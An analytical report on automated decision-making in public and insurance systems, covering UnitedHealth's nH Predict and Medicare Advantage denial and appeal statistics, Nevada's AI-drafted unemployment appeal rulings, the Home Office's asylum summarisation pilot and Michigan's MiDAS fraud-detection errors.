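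The plaintiffs allege that coordinators had little freedom to choose the later date. Drawing on STAT's reporting, they say UnitedHealth set a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the projections. For a 17-day forecast, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, each would in effect have to leave on the predicted day. If it applied to a coordinator's average, a coordinator who gave one patient ten extra days would have to cut a total of ten days from her other patients' stays.

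A coordinator under such a target can't deny care, but when the predicted day arrives, she decides whether to authorise more days and miss her target or refer the patient to a medical director. The target gives her a reason to refer doubtful cases that she might otherwise have approved herself, and only referred patients risk a denial. She may also have spent the previous two weeks arranging for the patient to leave on that day. If the family and the facility go along with this, the stay ends without a denial, so there is nothing for a doctor to review or the patient to appeal.

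A medical director who reads the records can still approve a longer stay. The harm a target does therefore depends partly on how often medical directors approve the cases referred to them, which naviHealth has not published. If they approve most of these cases, the target mainly wastes their time, though it may still harm patients who leave without their case being referred.

UnitedHealth Group argued in court that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because only medical directors deny care. It also offered documents to show that it did not pay those doctors based on how many requests they approved or denied. The documents would help rebut a claim that the company rewarded doctors for denials, but the alleged target applied to the coordinators, who choose the review date and decide which patients' cases a doctor reviews.

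The company's records could largely settle the matter. They should show how closely actual stays matched the forecasts, and whether the match became closer after a target was introduced. Even a forecast of human recovery that was right on average could not be right to within a few hours for most patients. In a July letter for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare for some of the relevant data, namely how long patients had stayed before receiving a notice that coverage would end, and how many who won an appeal then received another notice.

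### Rising denials and the 2021 test

The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff wrote the Senate report after obtaining more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for admission to post-acute care rose steeply during the period they studied. The rates cover admission to nursing facilities, to inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which offer more intensive therapy, and to long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with complex medical needs.

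| UnitedHealthcare's denial rate | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All three together | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

The staff linked the ninefold rise in the denial rate for nursing facilities to naviHealth, which managed these requests for its first full year in 2022. Regulators could not have noticed this rise in the data that insurers had to report, because UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

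The timing is consistent with nH Predict having caused the increase, but doesn't show that it did. Denials also rose sharply for the other two types of facility, where, according to Druga, naviHealth does not use the program. Humana had employed naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate for nursing facilities fell slightly, from 7.1% in 2019 to 6.3% in 2022. CVS's rate was about 19% throughout, higher than UnitedHealthcare's even in 2022. The figures are good evidence that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter, but a change of policy or training under the new management could explain this equally well, and the staff acknowledged that human discretion might explain the numbers.

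They also found meeting minutes about a test of another UnitedHealthcare program, the "HCE Auto Authorization Model". It sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those it would send to its review team. The sorting took account of how often the company already denied the service, the potential for fraud or waste, and the money the company would save by not having a person review the request. A high denial rate could reinforce itself, since a service that reviewers often deny will keep going to reviewers.

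In April 2021 an internal committee heard that initial testing of the model had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate". The model did not issue denials itself, but staff noted that clinicians who used it denied more requests. In the same minutes, UnitedHealthcare attributed the extra denials to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", meaning that earlier reviewers had approved some requests because they overlooked facts that counted against treatment. The committee gave the model tentative approval the following month.

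UnitedHealthcare's explanation is plausible, because a hurried reviewer can miss a reason to refuse as easily as a reason to approve. But a good search of the file should find both kinds of evidence, and the minutes mention only the kind that leads to denial. Reviewers who work faster and deny more may also be deferring too readily to the software's output, which would be automation bias. To distinguish these explanations, UnitedHealthcare could have asked doctors who did not know the software's findings to review the full files of the changed cases. The staff cited no such check. They also gave no figures for the size of the increase, and the test was not confined to post-acute care, so it can't account for the rates in the table.

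The same committee approved a separate tool that points reviewers to relevant evidence in a file. In internal testing, it cut six to ten minutes from each review. When members asked whether the tool might introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse remained responsible for verifying the evidence. That answer didn't show that reviewers would have the time or inclination to look beyond what the tool had highlighted.

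CVS reviewers could see recommendations from several automated tools when they decided a case. The company told the subcommittee that it did not direct reviewers to read these recommendations or base their decisions on them. CVS had also tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests the company thought it should deny.

### What the Inspector General counted

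In June 2026, the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the study had 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

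The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. So out of 1,000 requests, the insurers denied 120. Patients or their doctors appealed about 22 of these and didn't appeal the other 98. The insurers reversed 20 or 21 of the 22 appealed denials.

The 95% overturn rate therefore gives no direct evidence about most of the denials. If every reversal marks an error, the share of the 120 denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17% (about 20.5 denials), if none of the other 98 was wrong, to 99%, if all of them were. The appeals data alone cannot narrow this range. The true share is probably well below 99%, because patients presumably contest the worst denials. But some patients with good cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

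Even the 17% depends on treating every reversal as an error, although some reversals rest on new documents. Suppose a hospital requests a nursing-facility bed and sends only a diagnosis and a short note. The reviewer can't tell whether the patient needs daily therapy, and a medical director denies the request. Two days later the hospital sends a physiotherapist's assessment that the patient cannot stand without help, and the insurer approves the bed. Both decisions may have been right on the evidence at the time, but the patient had to wait for a bed she had needed from the start.

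UnitedHealthcare's staff thought missing information was part of the problem. In December 2022 a working group discussed how to collect "adequate clinical on the front end of the process" and avoid appeals, according to emails the subcommittee obtained. About 15% of naviHealth's requests still arrived through an older UnitedHealthcare website, and a naviHealth employee said the newer system's checklist made follow-up questions to the doctor's office much less likely. The group also wanted to use machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. The Senate staff suspected that the company would correct the denials patients were likely to contest and leave other wrong denials in place. The emails are consistent with that suspicion, but also with an attempt to learn from appeals and improve every decision.

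In the trade press, Connole quoted a nursing-home consultant, Alicia Cantinieri, who asked whether the first requests lacked documents or whether insurers were counting on most patients not to appeal. Both could be true. An insurer could also have a policy of reversing almost any denial that is appealed, which would put its overturn rate close to 100% whatever the merits of the denials. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of appealed nursing-facility denials, according to the senators' letter, so whether a denial was reversed on appeal depended almost entirely on whether anyone appealed it.

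KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* draws on a companion report by HHS OIG. Insurers eventually approved 95% of appealed denials for nursing facilities, compared with 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term acute care hospitals. Missing documents don't easily explain the gap, because doctors could send extra records in all three cases. Either new records help far more in nursing-facility cases, perhaps because the criteria are easier to meet, or the first decisions there are worse. HHS OIG concluded only that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and it expressed concern about the denials that nobody had appealed.

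Delays also affect patients while the parties argue about the cause. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. Many patients pay a daily charge for their hospital bed while they wait.

### A direct check on denials

HHS OIG had used a better method in an earlier study, published in 2022. Its experts examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, whether or not anyone had appealed. APTA (2022) reports that they found 13% of these denials were wrong, and also gives a figure of 18% for denied payments. For a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 13% would be about four percentage points.

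The overturn rate for Medicare Advantage as a whole has stayed above 80%, and was 80.7% in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. It covers only appealed denials, so it can't be used as the error rate for all denials, which experts put at 13% based on a sample.

The Inspector General estimated that, at the 13% rate, the insurers would have wrongly rejected 84,812 requests in 2019. The 13% is lower than the 17% minimum from the 2026 figures, but the two don't conflict because the earlier sample covered every kind of care, and the Inspector General found that post-acute facilities were among the areas where wrongful denials were most likely.

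The experts traced some of the errors to insurers that had asked for unnecessary documents, which weakens the defence that a reversal merely reflects new paperwork. If the first request contained enough to approve the admission, the denial was wrong even if the insurer reversed it only after receiving another document. An auditor would have to compare what the reviewer had on the first day with what Medicare's rules required. By reviewing 250 randomly chosen nursing-facility denials that nobody appealed, experts could estimate the error rate of such denials to within about six percentage points, which would narrow the range of 17% to 99% accordingly.

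### naviHealth's share of the denials

naviHealth processed half of all the nursing-facility requests in the 2026 study. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. HHS OIG asked whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly. Its figures do not adjust for differences between patients, so part of the gap could come from the kinds of request that naviHealth receives.

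These denial rates do not test nH Predict. By Druga's account, naviHealth had stopped running the program for admission requests in May 2023, more than a year before the month that HHS OIG studied. The study also covers only the beginning of a stay, while the main allegation against nH Predict concerns the end. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, Becker's summary of the two reports, gives naviHealth's denial rates as 68% for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% for long-term acute care hospitals. The company says it does not use the program in those settings either. If Druga is right, naviHealth's reviewers and doctors made all these denials without a forecast, and removing nH Predict would not have prevented them.

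The best-known figure about nH Predict itself is the "90% error rate" that the plaintiffs allege. It is also an overturn rate. According to the plaintiffs, more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but this doesn't measure how many of all the denials were wrong. If patients appealed 18% of denials, as in the 2026 study, a 90% overturn rate would mean that about 16% of all denials were reversed.

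### *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The estate of Gene Lokken brought the case in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, along with other members of UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans or their families. On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on matters such as whether a patient deserved more care. He allowed two claims to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith.

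Both depend on a promise in the plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. The court will ask whether UnitedHealth kept that promise when it used nH Predict. As in the case against Cigna, the plaintiffs could win without proving that any denial was medically wrong. UnitedHealth could win by showing that its medical directors actually made the decisions, even if some of those decisions were bad. The alleged 1% target falls between these positions, because a physician would make the final decision on each denial while the software influenced which patients reached a physician and when. Tunheim has not ruled whether that would break the promise.

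In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to let UnitedHealth limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court's *Order* (2026) of 9 March then required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what UnitedHealth hoped to gain from it and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce its internal AI Review Board's records on the program, but it may withhold the source code, the data and the medical guidelines behind it.

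The order also covers performance reviews, pay and discipline from November 2017 onwards for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. These records should show whether the 1% target existed, whether it applied to each patient or to an average, and what happened to staff who missed it. Documents on nursing-facility policies go back to January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs will be able to compare practices before and after the change. The Senate staff could hardly do this because their data on denial rates began in 2019.

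In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent a class. UnitedHealth has until 4 March 2027 to oppose the request, and the plaintiffs have until 5 April to reply. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The proposed class consists of members who lost benefits "due to Defendants' use of nH Predict", so membership depends on whether nH Predict caused the loss, which is in dispute. A notice that coverage has ended won't show whether the patient's doctor would have decided differently without the forecast.

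During the dispute over documents, UnitedHealth Group offered the plaintiffs the records of a statistically valid random sample of the proposed class so that they could identify more of the staff involved. It said the plaintiffs never replied. Independent doctors could also use those records to estimate how many of the stays UnitedHealthcare ended too soon, much as HHS OIG's experts reviewed records for their 2022 study.

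## Machine-written case summaries: Nevada's benefit appeals and the Home Office's asylum pilot

Nevada's employment agency and Britain's Home Office have both turned to language models to condense long hearings and interviews for the officials who decide the cases. A written summary seems to give a reviewer much more to go on than the two codes Cigna's medical directors had, but software has chosen the facts in it, and the reviewer may never open the file they came from. The British cases are asylum claims, where a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution. The Home Office's pilot is relevant to insurance because specialists checked every summary and the department published the share they rejected.

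### From a file to a summary

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. To get a summary, software sends the model the text of the file and an instruction, such as "summarise this claim for a handler in 300 words". The model writes its answer piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of all the text so far. Its only information about the case is the text it receives. If the software could not read a scanned letter, or nobody transcribed a telephone call, the summary will lack them however good the model is.

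A 60-page file may contain 20,000 words, so a 300-word summary leaves out more than 98% of them. Most of the omitted text is unimportant, but which sentences matter depends on the legal question, and a remark that looks like small talk may settle that question.

The model can also invent a fact, an error usually called a hallucination, because it writes likely sentences, which may be false. If most burglary claims mention a police report, the model may mention one in the summary of a claim that has none. It may also keep a fact but change how certain it sounds, for instance by turning "I think I locked the back door" into "the claimant locked the back door".

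### The sister on page 41

In an invented home insurance claim, a man who lives alone goes into hospital on 2 January, and a pipe bursts in his kitchen on 10 February. His policy excludes water damage if nobody has slept in the house for more than 30 days in a row. The file has 60 pages, mostly repair estimates, photographs and the transcript of a long telephone call. On page 41, while explaining how he knows the boiler was working in January, the man says, "My sister stayed the weekend of the 17th to let the engineer in." The house was therefore never empty for much more than three weeks at a time, so the insurer should pay.

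The model treats the remark as a detail about the boiler and leaves it out. Its summary reads: "Policyholder lives alone and was in hospital from 2 January. Kitchen pipe burst on 10 February, 39 days later. Policy excludes water damage after 30 days without an occupant. Recommendation: decline."

Every fact in this summary is correct, and the reviewer can confirm the dates, the subtraction and the policy wording. But the model could have written the same summary if the sister had never come, so the reviewer can't tell from it whether she did. Like Cigna's medical directors, the reviewer would gain little from more time. An experienced handler might think to ask whether anyone else had stayed in the house, but would have no more reason to ask here than in cases where the house really was empty.

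The other two kinds of error at least leave something in the summary to check. If the model had invented the sentence "Policyholder confirmed that the house was unoccupied", a reviewer who looked for that confirmation would not find it. If the model had written "Policyholder claims a relative visited in January", it would have made a firm statement sound doubtful and turned an overnight stay into a visit, but the reviewer would know to ask about the relative.

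### Nevada's draft rulings

When Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) refuses someone unemployment benefits, they can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears both sides and writes a decision. By 2023 more than 40,000 appeals were pending, many left over from the pandemic. The agency began working with Google in September 2023 on a system to draft the referees' decisions, and in August 2024 the state approved a $1 million contract.

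Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the plan shortly afterwards. A Google model receives the hearing transcript and the documents in evidence. It also retrieves passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, which is meant to keep its output close to real sources. It then recommends whether the referee should approve, deny or modify the claim. The referee signs and issues the decision if they agree with it; otherwise they revise the draft, and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

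These investigations could show the agency where the model goes wrong. They also make overriding the model more work than signing off on its finding, so a referee with many cases waiting may let a doubtful finding stand. Much depends on whether the agency examines the model's errors or the referee's reasons for overriding it.

Retrieval does not guarantee accuracy. Gizmodo cited a Yale and Stanford study of commercial legal research tools that also use retrieval. Between 17% and 33% of their answers were wrong or misleading, and 18% to 63% were incomplete. These rates are a poor guide to Nevada's system today, because the tools date from 2024 or earlier, models have improved a great deal since, and answering a legal question is a different task from condensing a hearing.

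### Five minutes or thirty-five

DETR bought the system mainly for speed, but its estimates have changed. *Nevada has a large backlog of unemployment benefits appeals* (American City and County, 2024) reported the original promise that three hours' work could take five minutes. Carl Stanfield, the agency's chief information officer, gave a breakdown in *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (Route Fifty, 2025). The latest estimate is in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (The Nevada Independent, March 2026).

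| Date of estimate | Referee working alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to 3 hours | As little as 5 minutes |
| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes for the draft, 3 to 5 for the referee |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes for the draft, 10 to 30 for human review |

On the 2026 figures, an appeal takes between 15 and 35 minutes, so a referee who could have written a simple decision in ten minutes would lose time. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, made the milder criticism that the gain on simpler cases shrinks to almost nothing in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent. The savings all come from the long cases, which are also the hardest to check. Stanfield said a hearing can last five hours. At an ordinary speaking pace that is about 45,000 words, which would take around three hours to read, so a referee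 with 30 minutes can't read the whole transcript. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, told Gizmodo that the agency would get the savings it wants only "if the review is very cursory".

Stanfield answers that the referees do not need to reread everything because they conducted the hearing themselves. This gives them an advantage over Cigna's doctors or the handler in the burst-pipe claim. A referee who remembers the testimony has evidence that did not come from the model, and would probably notice if a draft included a witness who never appeared. She would find it harder to notice that a draft left out one remark from the third hour, especially if she has held other hearings since.

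Delay also harms claimants, some of whom can't pay their rent while they wait. Amy Perez, who oversaw the modernisation of unemployment systems in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that the project could be worthwhile if people were paid sooner and referees had time to review cases thoroughly. She added that agencies should first establish that such tools are at least as good as a human, and only then use them.

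### What counts as a correct draft

DETR tested the model on old appeals. According to The Nevada Independent, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, said both faults had been fixed, but that teaching the model to make accurate rulings "is taking a lot longer than we thought". Overlooking documents is the more worrying fault because a referee can look up a citation but may not be able to tell from the draft that an omitted document exists. Testing on old cases can expose such omissions because the agency can compare the draft with the referee's earlier decision.

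The contract required a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers judged the decision correct nine times out of ten. The state wants the actual rate to be somewhat higher. At 90%, referees would have to catch 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. The threshold doesn't show whether that is worse than the old system, because it doesn't include how often referees err when they write decisions themselves. It also measures only whether the decision is right, and a draft could reach the right result while misstating the evidence.

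A factual error may be difficult to correct if the referee misses it. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If a referee signs a decision that rests on something the model invented, a court may therefore be unable to overturn it.

### Nevada's position in 2026

Accounts differ on when Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) started using the system. In its award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency claimed that the system had cut the time for decisions by up to 75% and significantly improved consistency. Stanfield also spoke in May 2025 as if referees were already using it, and said the backlog was "pretty much caught up". But The Nevada Independent reported in March 2026 that the agency would begin using it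 in the coming weeks, after disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch. By then the expected cost had risen to $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million.

The award entry's results are hard to accept if the system was still in testing. The system also can't deserve much credit for clearing the backlog, because people had done most of that work before it was ready. Sewell told Gizmodo in 2024, when the launch was still months away, that the agency had already cut the backlog from 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000. Other reports from that summer said more than 10,000 remained.

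By September 2026, DETR had begun using the technology in appeals, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Dina Neal said that nobody had reviewed where the system had failed or where automation bias might have occurred. Senator Edgar Flores said lawmakers had heard of people who were denied benefits and could not reach a person during the appeals process, though he did not establish that the Google system was the cause. A legislative committee has approved a request to draft a bill on government use of AI for the session that begins in February 2027.

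A governance committee at DETR was supposed to check for hallucinations and bias, meeting weekly while the agency tuned the model and quarterly after its launch. If the committee records how often referees revise drafts, and why, it could use those records to answer some of Neal's questions. A falling revision rate could come from better drafts or from less careful referees. To find out which, the agency could have other referees listen to the recordings of a few randomly chosen hearings and decide those cases without the draft.

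### The Home Office's pilot

An asylum interview can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more. The Home Office built a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation to condense these transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises the department's information on conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on small pilots of both tools.

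The department gave the summary tool to two decision-making units, chosen because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 officials used summaries and 15 worked without them. In a second round in September and October, 45 used summaries and 15 did not. Officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies that the review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. So officials did not, on average, simply read the summary and decide, although they logged the times themselves and a few may have done so.

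Technical specialists checked every summary before any official saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. In Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, Tim Squirrell of the campaign group Foxglove said the chatbot made "such serious errors" that its work has to be discarded nearly 10% of the time. The evaluation does not grade the errors by seriousness, so a rejected summary may have had an unimportant date wrong or left out the main reason a person fled.

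The pilot's results do not show what happens when officials receive a faulty summary, because they worked only with summaries that a specialist had already passed. If the department drops this check after the pilot and the error rate stays the same, 9% of the summaries officials receive will be faulty. If it keeps the check, it has to subtract the specialists' time from the 23 minutes saved.

Only 26 of the 60 officials in the first round replied to the user survey, and the department set aside the second round's results because just six people had answered. The published percentages match whole numbers out of 26. Twenty respondents (77%) said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 (42%) thought it gave the right amount of information. Six (23%) were not fully confident in it, which does not mean that 23% of the summaries had errors.

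### Did the summaries change decisions?

The Home Office concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality" after its assessors checked a sample of decisions from both groups and found that a similar proportion were sound. The evaluation does not give the sample size or the proportions. Even if the assessors had checked all 429 logged cases and found about 85% of the decisions sound, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about eight percentage points. The tool could therefore have made decisions noticeably worse or better without the pilot detecting it.

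The department also interviewed 11 users about whether they relied on the summaries too much, and none felt that a summary had influenced a decision. People are poor judges of whether a summary has influenced them. An official who read in a summary that an applicant had changed his story might search the transcript for the contradiction and believe she had found it herself.

To test directly how summaries affect judgement, the department could give two groups of officials the same transcripts from closed cases. One group would also receive an accurate summary and the other a summary with a decisive fact missing, and the department would compare their decisions. It could use real errors that the specialists have already found. The pilot included no such test, so it measured reading speed much better than the effect on judgement.

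Asylum interviews also bring a difficulty that is less common in insurance, because the applicant often speaks through an interpreter and the decision may depend on whether his account is consistent. A summary that gives March instead of May for an arrest could make an honest person appear to contradict himself. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a policy paper by a digital rights organisation, warns that interviews with people whose first language is not English increase the risk of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the department acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test this properly for every group.

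The department recommended correcting the tool's limitations before a full launch. In a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (Norris, 2025), the minister Alex Norris said that the policy search was available to all asylum decision-makers and that the summary tool would launch fully in the new year. A 2026 legal opinion, reported by the immigration news service EIN, treats both tools as in use. When an MP asked how the department was monitoring the early stages, Norris replied, in *Asylum* (2026), that officials can't use the summary tool to decide a claim. The tool issues no decisions, but the evaluation does not explain what would stop a hurried official from relying on the summary and skimming the transcript.

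### Links, counter-evidence and the full file

The simplest remedy is to link each statement in a summary to the page it came from. The Home Office left such references out of its pilot to keep the software simple, and some officials said they saved little time as a result. Links make invented facts and changes of weight easier to catch. In the burst-pipe claim, a reviewer who clicked a link beside "Policyholder confirmed that the house was unoccupied" would see that he hadn't confirmed it on the linked page. But links don't reveal omissions. In the correct summary that left out the sister, every fact would have a link that checked out, and the reviewer might trust the summary more than before.

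The policy search tool gives references, and the Home Office requires officials to open the full policy document. Of 39 users who answered a survey, 79% were confident that the tool's answers represented the document accurately, and 5% (two people) were not. This looks better than the result for the summaries, but the tasks and survey questions differed, so it is only weak evidence that the references led to the better result.

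Another approach is to have the model list the evidence against its recommendation. A general request for counter-arguments may produce a few bland caveats that reviewers learn to skip. A request about the specific policy condition should work better: "Find every passage that suggests someone slept in the house after 2 January." The sister's weekend is an obvious answer, although it was easy to pass over in a summary of the whole claim. However, somebody has to identify the right condition, and the model can search only the documents it receives. If a document never reached Nevada's model in testing, asking a second question would not have helped.

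A reviewer who reads the file first can catch an omission because she already knows what should be in the summary, but she loses most of the time the summary would have saved. It can still serve as a reminder later, which is how users in the Home Office pilot described it. Insurers could recover some of that time by requiring a full file review only before an adverse decision. The man with the burst pipe would then get his money, though the insurer would also pay some claims it would have refused after a full reading.

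The person whose case is being decided could do some of this checking, with very little work for the agency. The man would see at once that the summary does not mention his sister, and the reviewer could confirm it on page 41. But he has to know that the summary exists and have a chance to correct it before the decision. Asylum applicants are not told when officials use the tools in their cases, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, and Nevada does not ask claimants for consent. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for full transparency, an independent investigation and remedies for the applicants affected. An asylum applicant would also need the summary in a language he can read, and translation could introduce new errors.

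## Benefit fraud by data matching: Michigan in 2013 and Britain in 2025

Michigan's unemployment agency and Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), both looked for benefit fraud by comparing records that different organisations held about the same person. When two records didn't match, the agencies treated this as a sign of fraud or error and left the claimant to explain it. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people, in most cases without staff involvement. In 2025, HMRC suspended child benefit for 23,794 families, with a member of staff making each decision.

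### How data matching works

Data matching compares two lists, such as people who claim unemployment benefit and people whose employers report paying them wages. Software links entries that seem to belong to the same person, usually by name, date of birth and an official number, and flags the case if the entries seem incompatible. An agency can check millions of people this way without troubling most of them, and it no longer has to rely on claimants to report changes in their circumstances.

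A mismatch shows only that the records differ. One of them may be wrong, or the software may have linked two different people. Both records may be correct but cover different periods, which can easily happen with wages. For example, a woman might earn $650 a week for eight weeks, lose her job, and claim benefit for the remaining five weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $5,200 for the quarter. If the software spreads this evenly over 13 weeks, it shows her earning $400 every week, including the five in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. The agency now has five apparently false statements, although neither she nor her employer has made a mistake.

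A missing record can mislead too. If a mother flies to Spain and comes home by ferry, a database of flights will show her departure but not her return. The agency may then write to ask where she is, but use an address she left last year. When she doesn't reply, the agency has two reasons to think she has emigrated, both of which come from gaps in its information.

### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology. It also decided older cases, some from 2007. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, a lawyer for the state disclosed at a court hearing that the agency had used MiDAS to search earlier claims for possible fraud.

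Claimants described the process in two lawsuits, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* in the state courts and *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* in the federal courts. An apparent conflict between a claimant's statements and an employer's records triggered a questionnaire. Some of these conflicts came from spreading a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. The questionnaire asked, among other things, whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits. She had ten days to answer. If she didn't, or if the software classified her answers as unsatisfactory, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. The agency often sent the questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which people who had stopped claiming years earlier had little reason to check.

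Fraud requires intent, and neither a wage record nor an unanswered questionnaire can establish it. At most, the wage record suggests that the agency paid too much. The claimant may have lied, but she may also have misread the form or entered her earnings under the wrong week.

Michigan Public (2016) reported that people accused of fraud had 30 days to contest the finding. After that, the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds. If the woman in the example had received $300 a week for five weeks, she could have lost $6,000 over $1,500 in benefits she was entitled to.

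Michigan's Auditor General found that the agency never notified many of the people it accused. The agency's 2014 notices were so poor that people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) covered a further audit, which found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. Even someone who opened the letter in time might not have known which employer or week to ask about.

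### What Michigan found when it looked again

The agency later reviewed its own fraud findings, starting with those that MiDAS had made alone. Of the first 22,427 it examined, 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Most accounts of MiDAS take their 93% error rate from these figures. The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases that had involved staff. Halfway through, it had reversed 44% of them according to the Associated Press (2017), or 47.5% according to the agency's own statement of the same day, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

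The final results came in August 2017. The case counts and percentages in the table come from *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, published by the Small Business Association of Michigan (SBAM). The other two rows are calculated from those figures.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
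| Findings reversed (approx.) | 34,200 | 9,900 |
| Findings upheld (approx.) | 6,000 | 12,600 |

The share of the computer's findings found to be wrong therefore fell from 93% to 85% once the agency had reviewed more of them. If the first batch is part of the 40,195, about 74% of the rest were also wrong. Across both groups, the agency reversed 43,928 findings, or 70%.

These are better estimates of error than the overturn rates in the Medicare Advantage cases, because the agency reviewed findings whether or not anyone had appealed. The Auditor General had reported that only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal, which implies that 92% of the appealed findings were wrong, compared with 70% of all those in the review. The appeal figures therefore overstated the error rate somewhat, but most of the findings were wrong. However, the agency was judging its own work, and a reversal withdraws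 the accusation of fraud without showing that the original payment was correct.

The difference between the 85% and 44% error rates could overstate or understate how much the investigators helped. The agency did not refer cases to them at random. If it sent them the cases with the strongest evidence of fraud, the error rate would have been lower even if they had added nothing. The review also covered only findings of fraud, so the figures leave out anyone an investigator cleared, and the investigators may have done more good than the table shows.

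Even so, investigators failed to catch about 9,900 wrong findings. The published figures do not separate cases where the investigator phoned the employer from cases where the investigator only read the file. An investigator who had only two conflicting wage records and an unanswered questionnaire had the same grounds for finding fraud as the software. A call to the employer to ask for the dates of work would have cleared the woman in the example within minutes.

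The agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings. By May 2017, employees were investigating the cases and making the decisions themselves.

### *Bauserman* and the settlement

Attorney Jennifer Lord filed *Bauserman* in 2015 on behalf of people whom the agency had wrongly accused. In 2017 the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled that they had sued too late, because it counted the six-month limit from the agency's notice of the fraud finding. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six months began when the state took their money. This rule is fairer to someone who never saw the notice and learned of the accusation when a tax refund failed to arrive.

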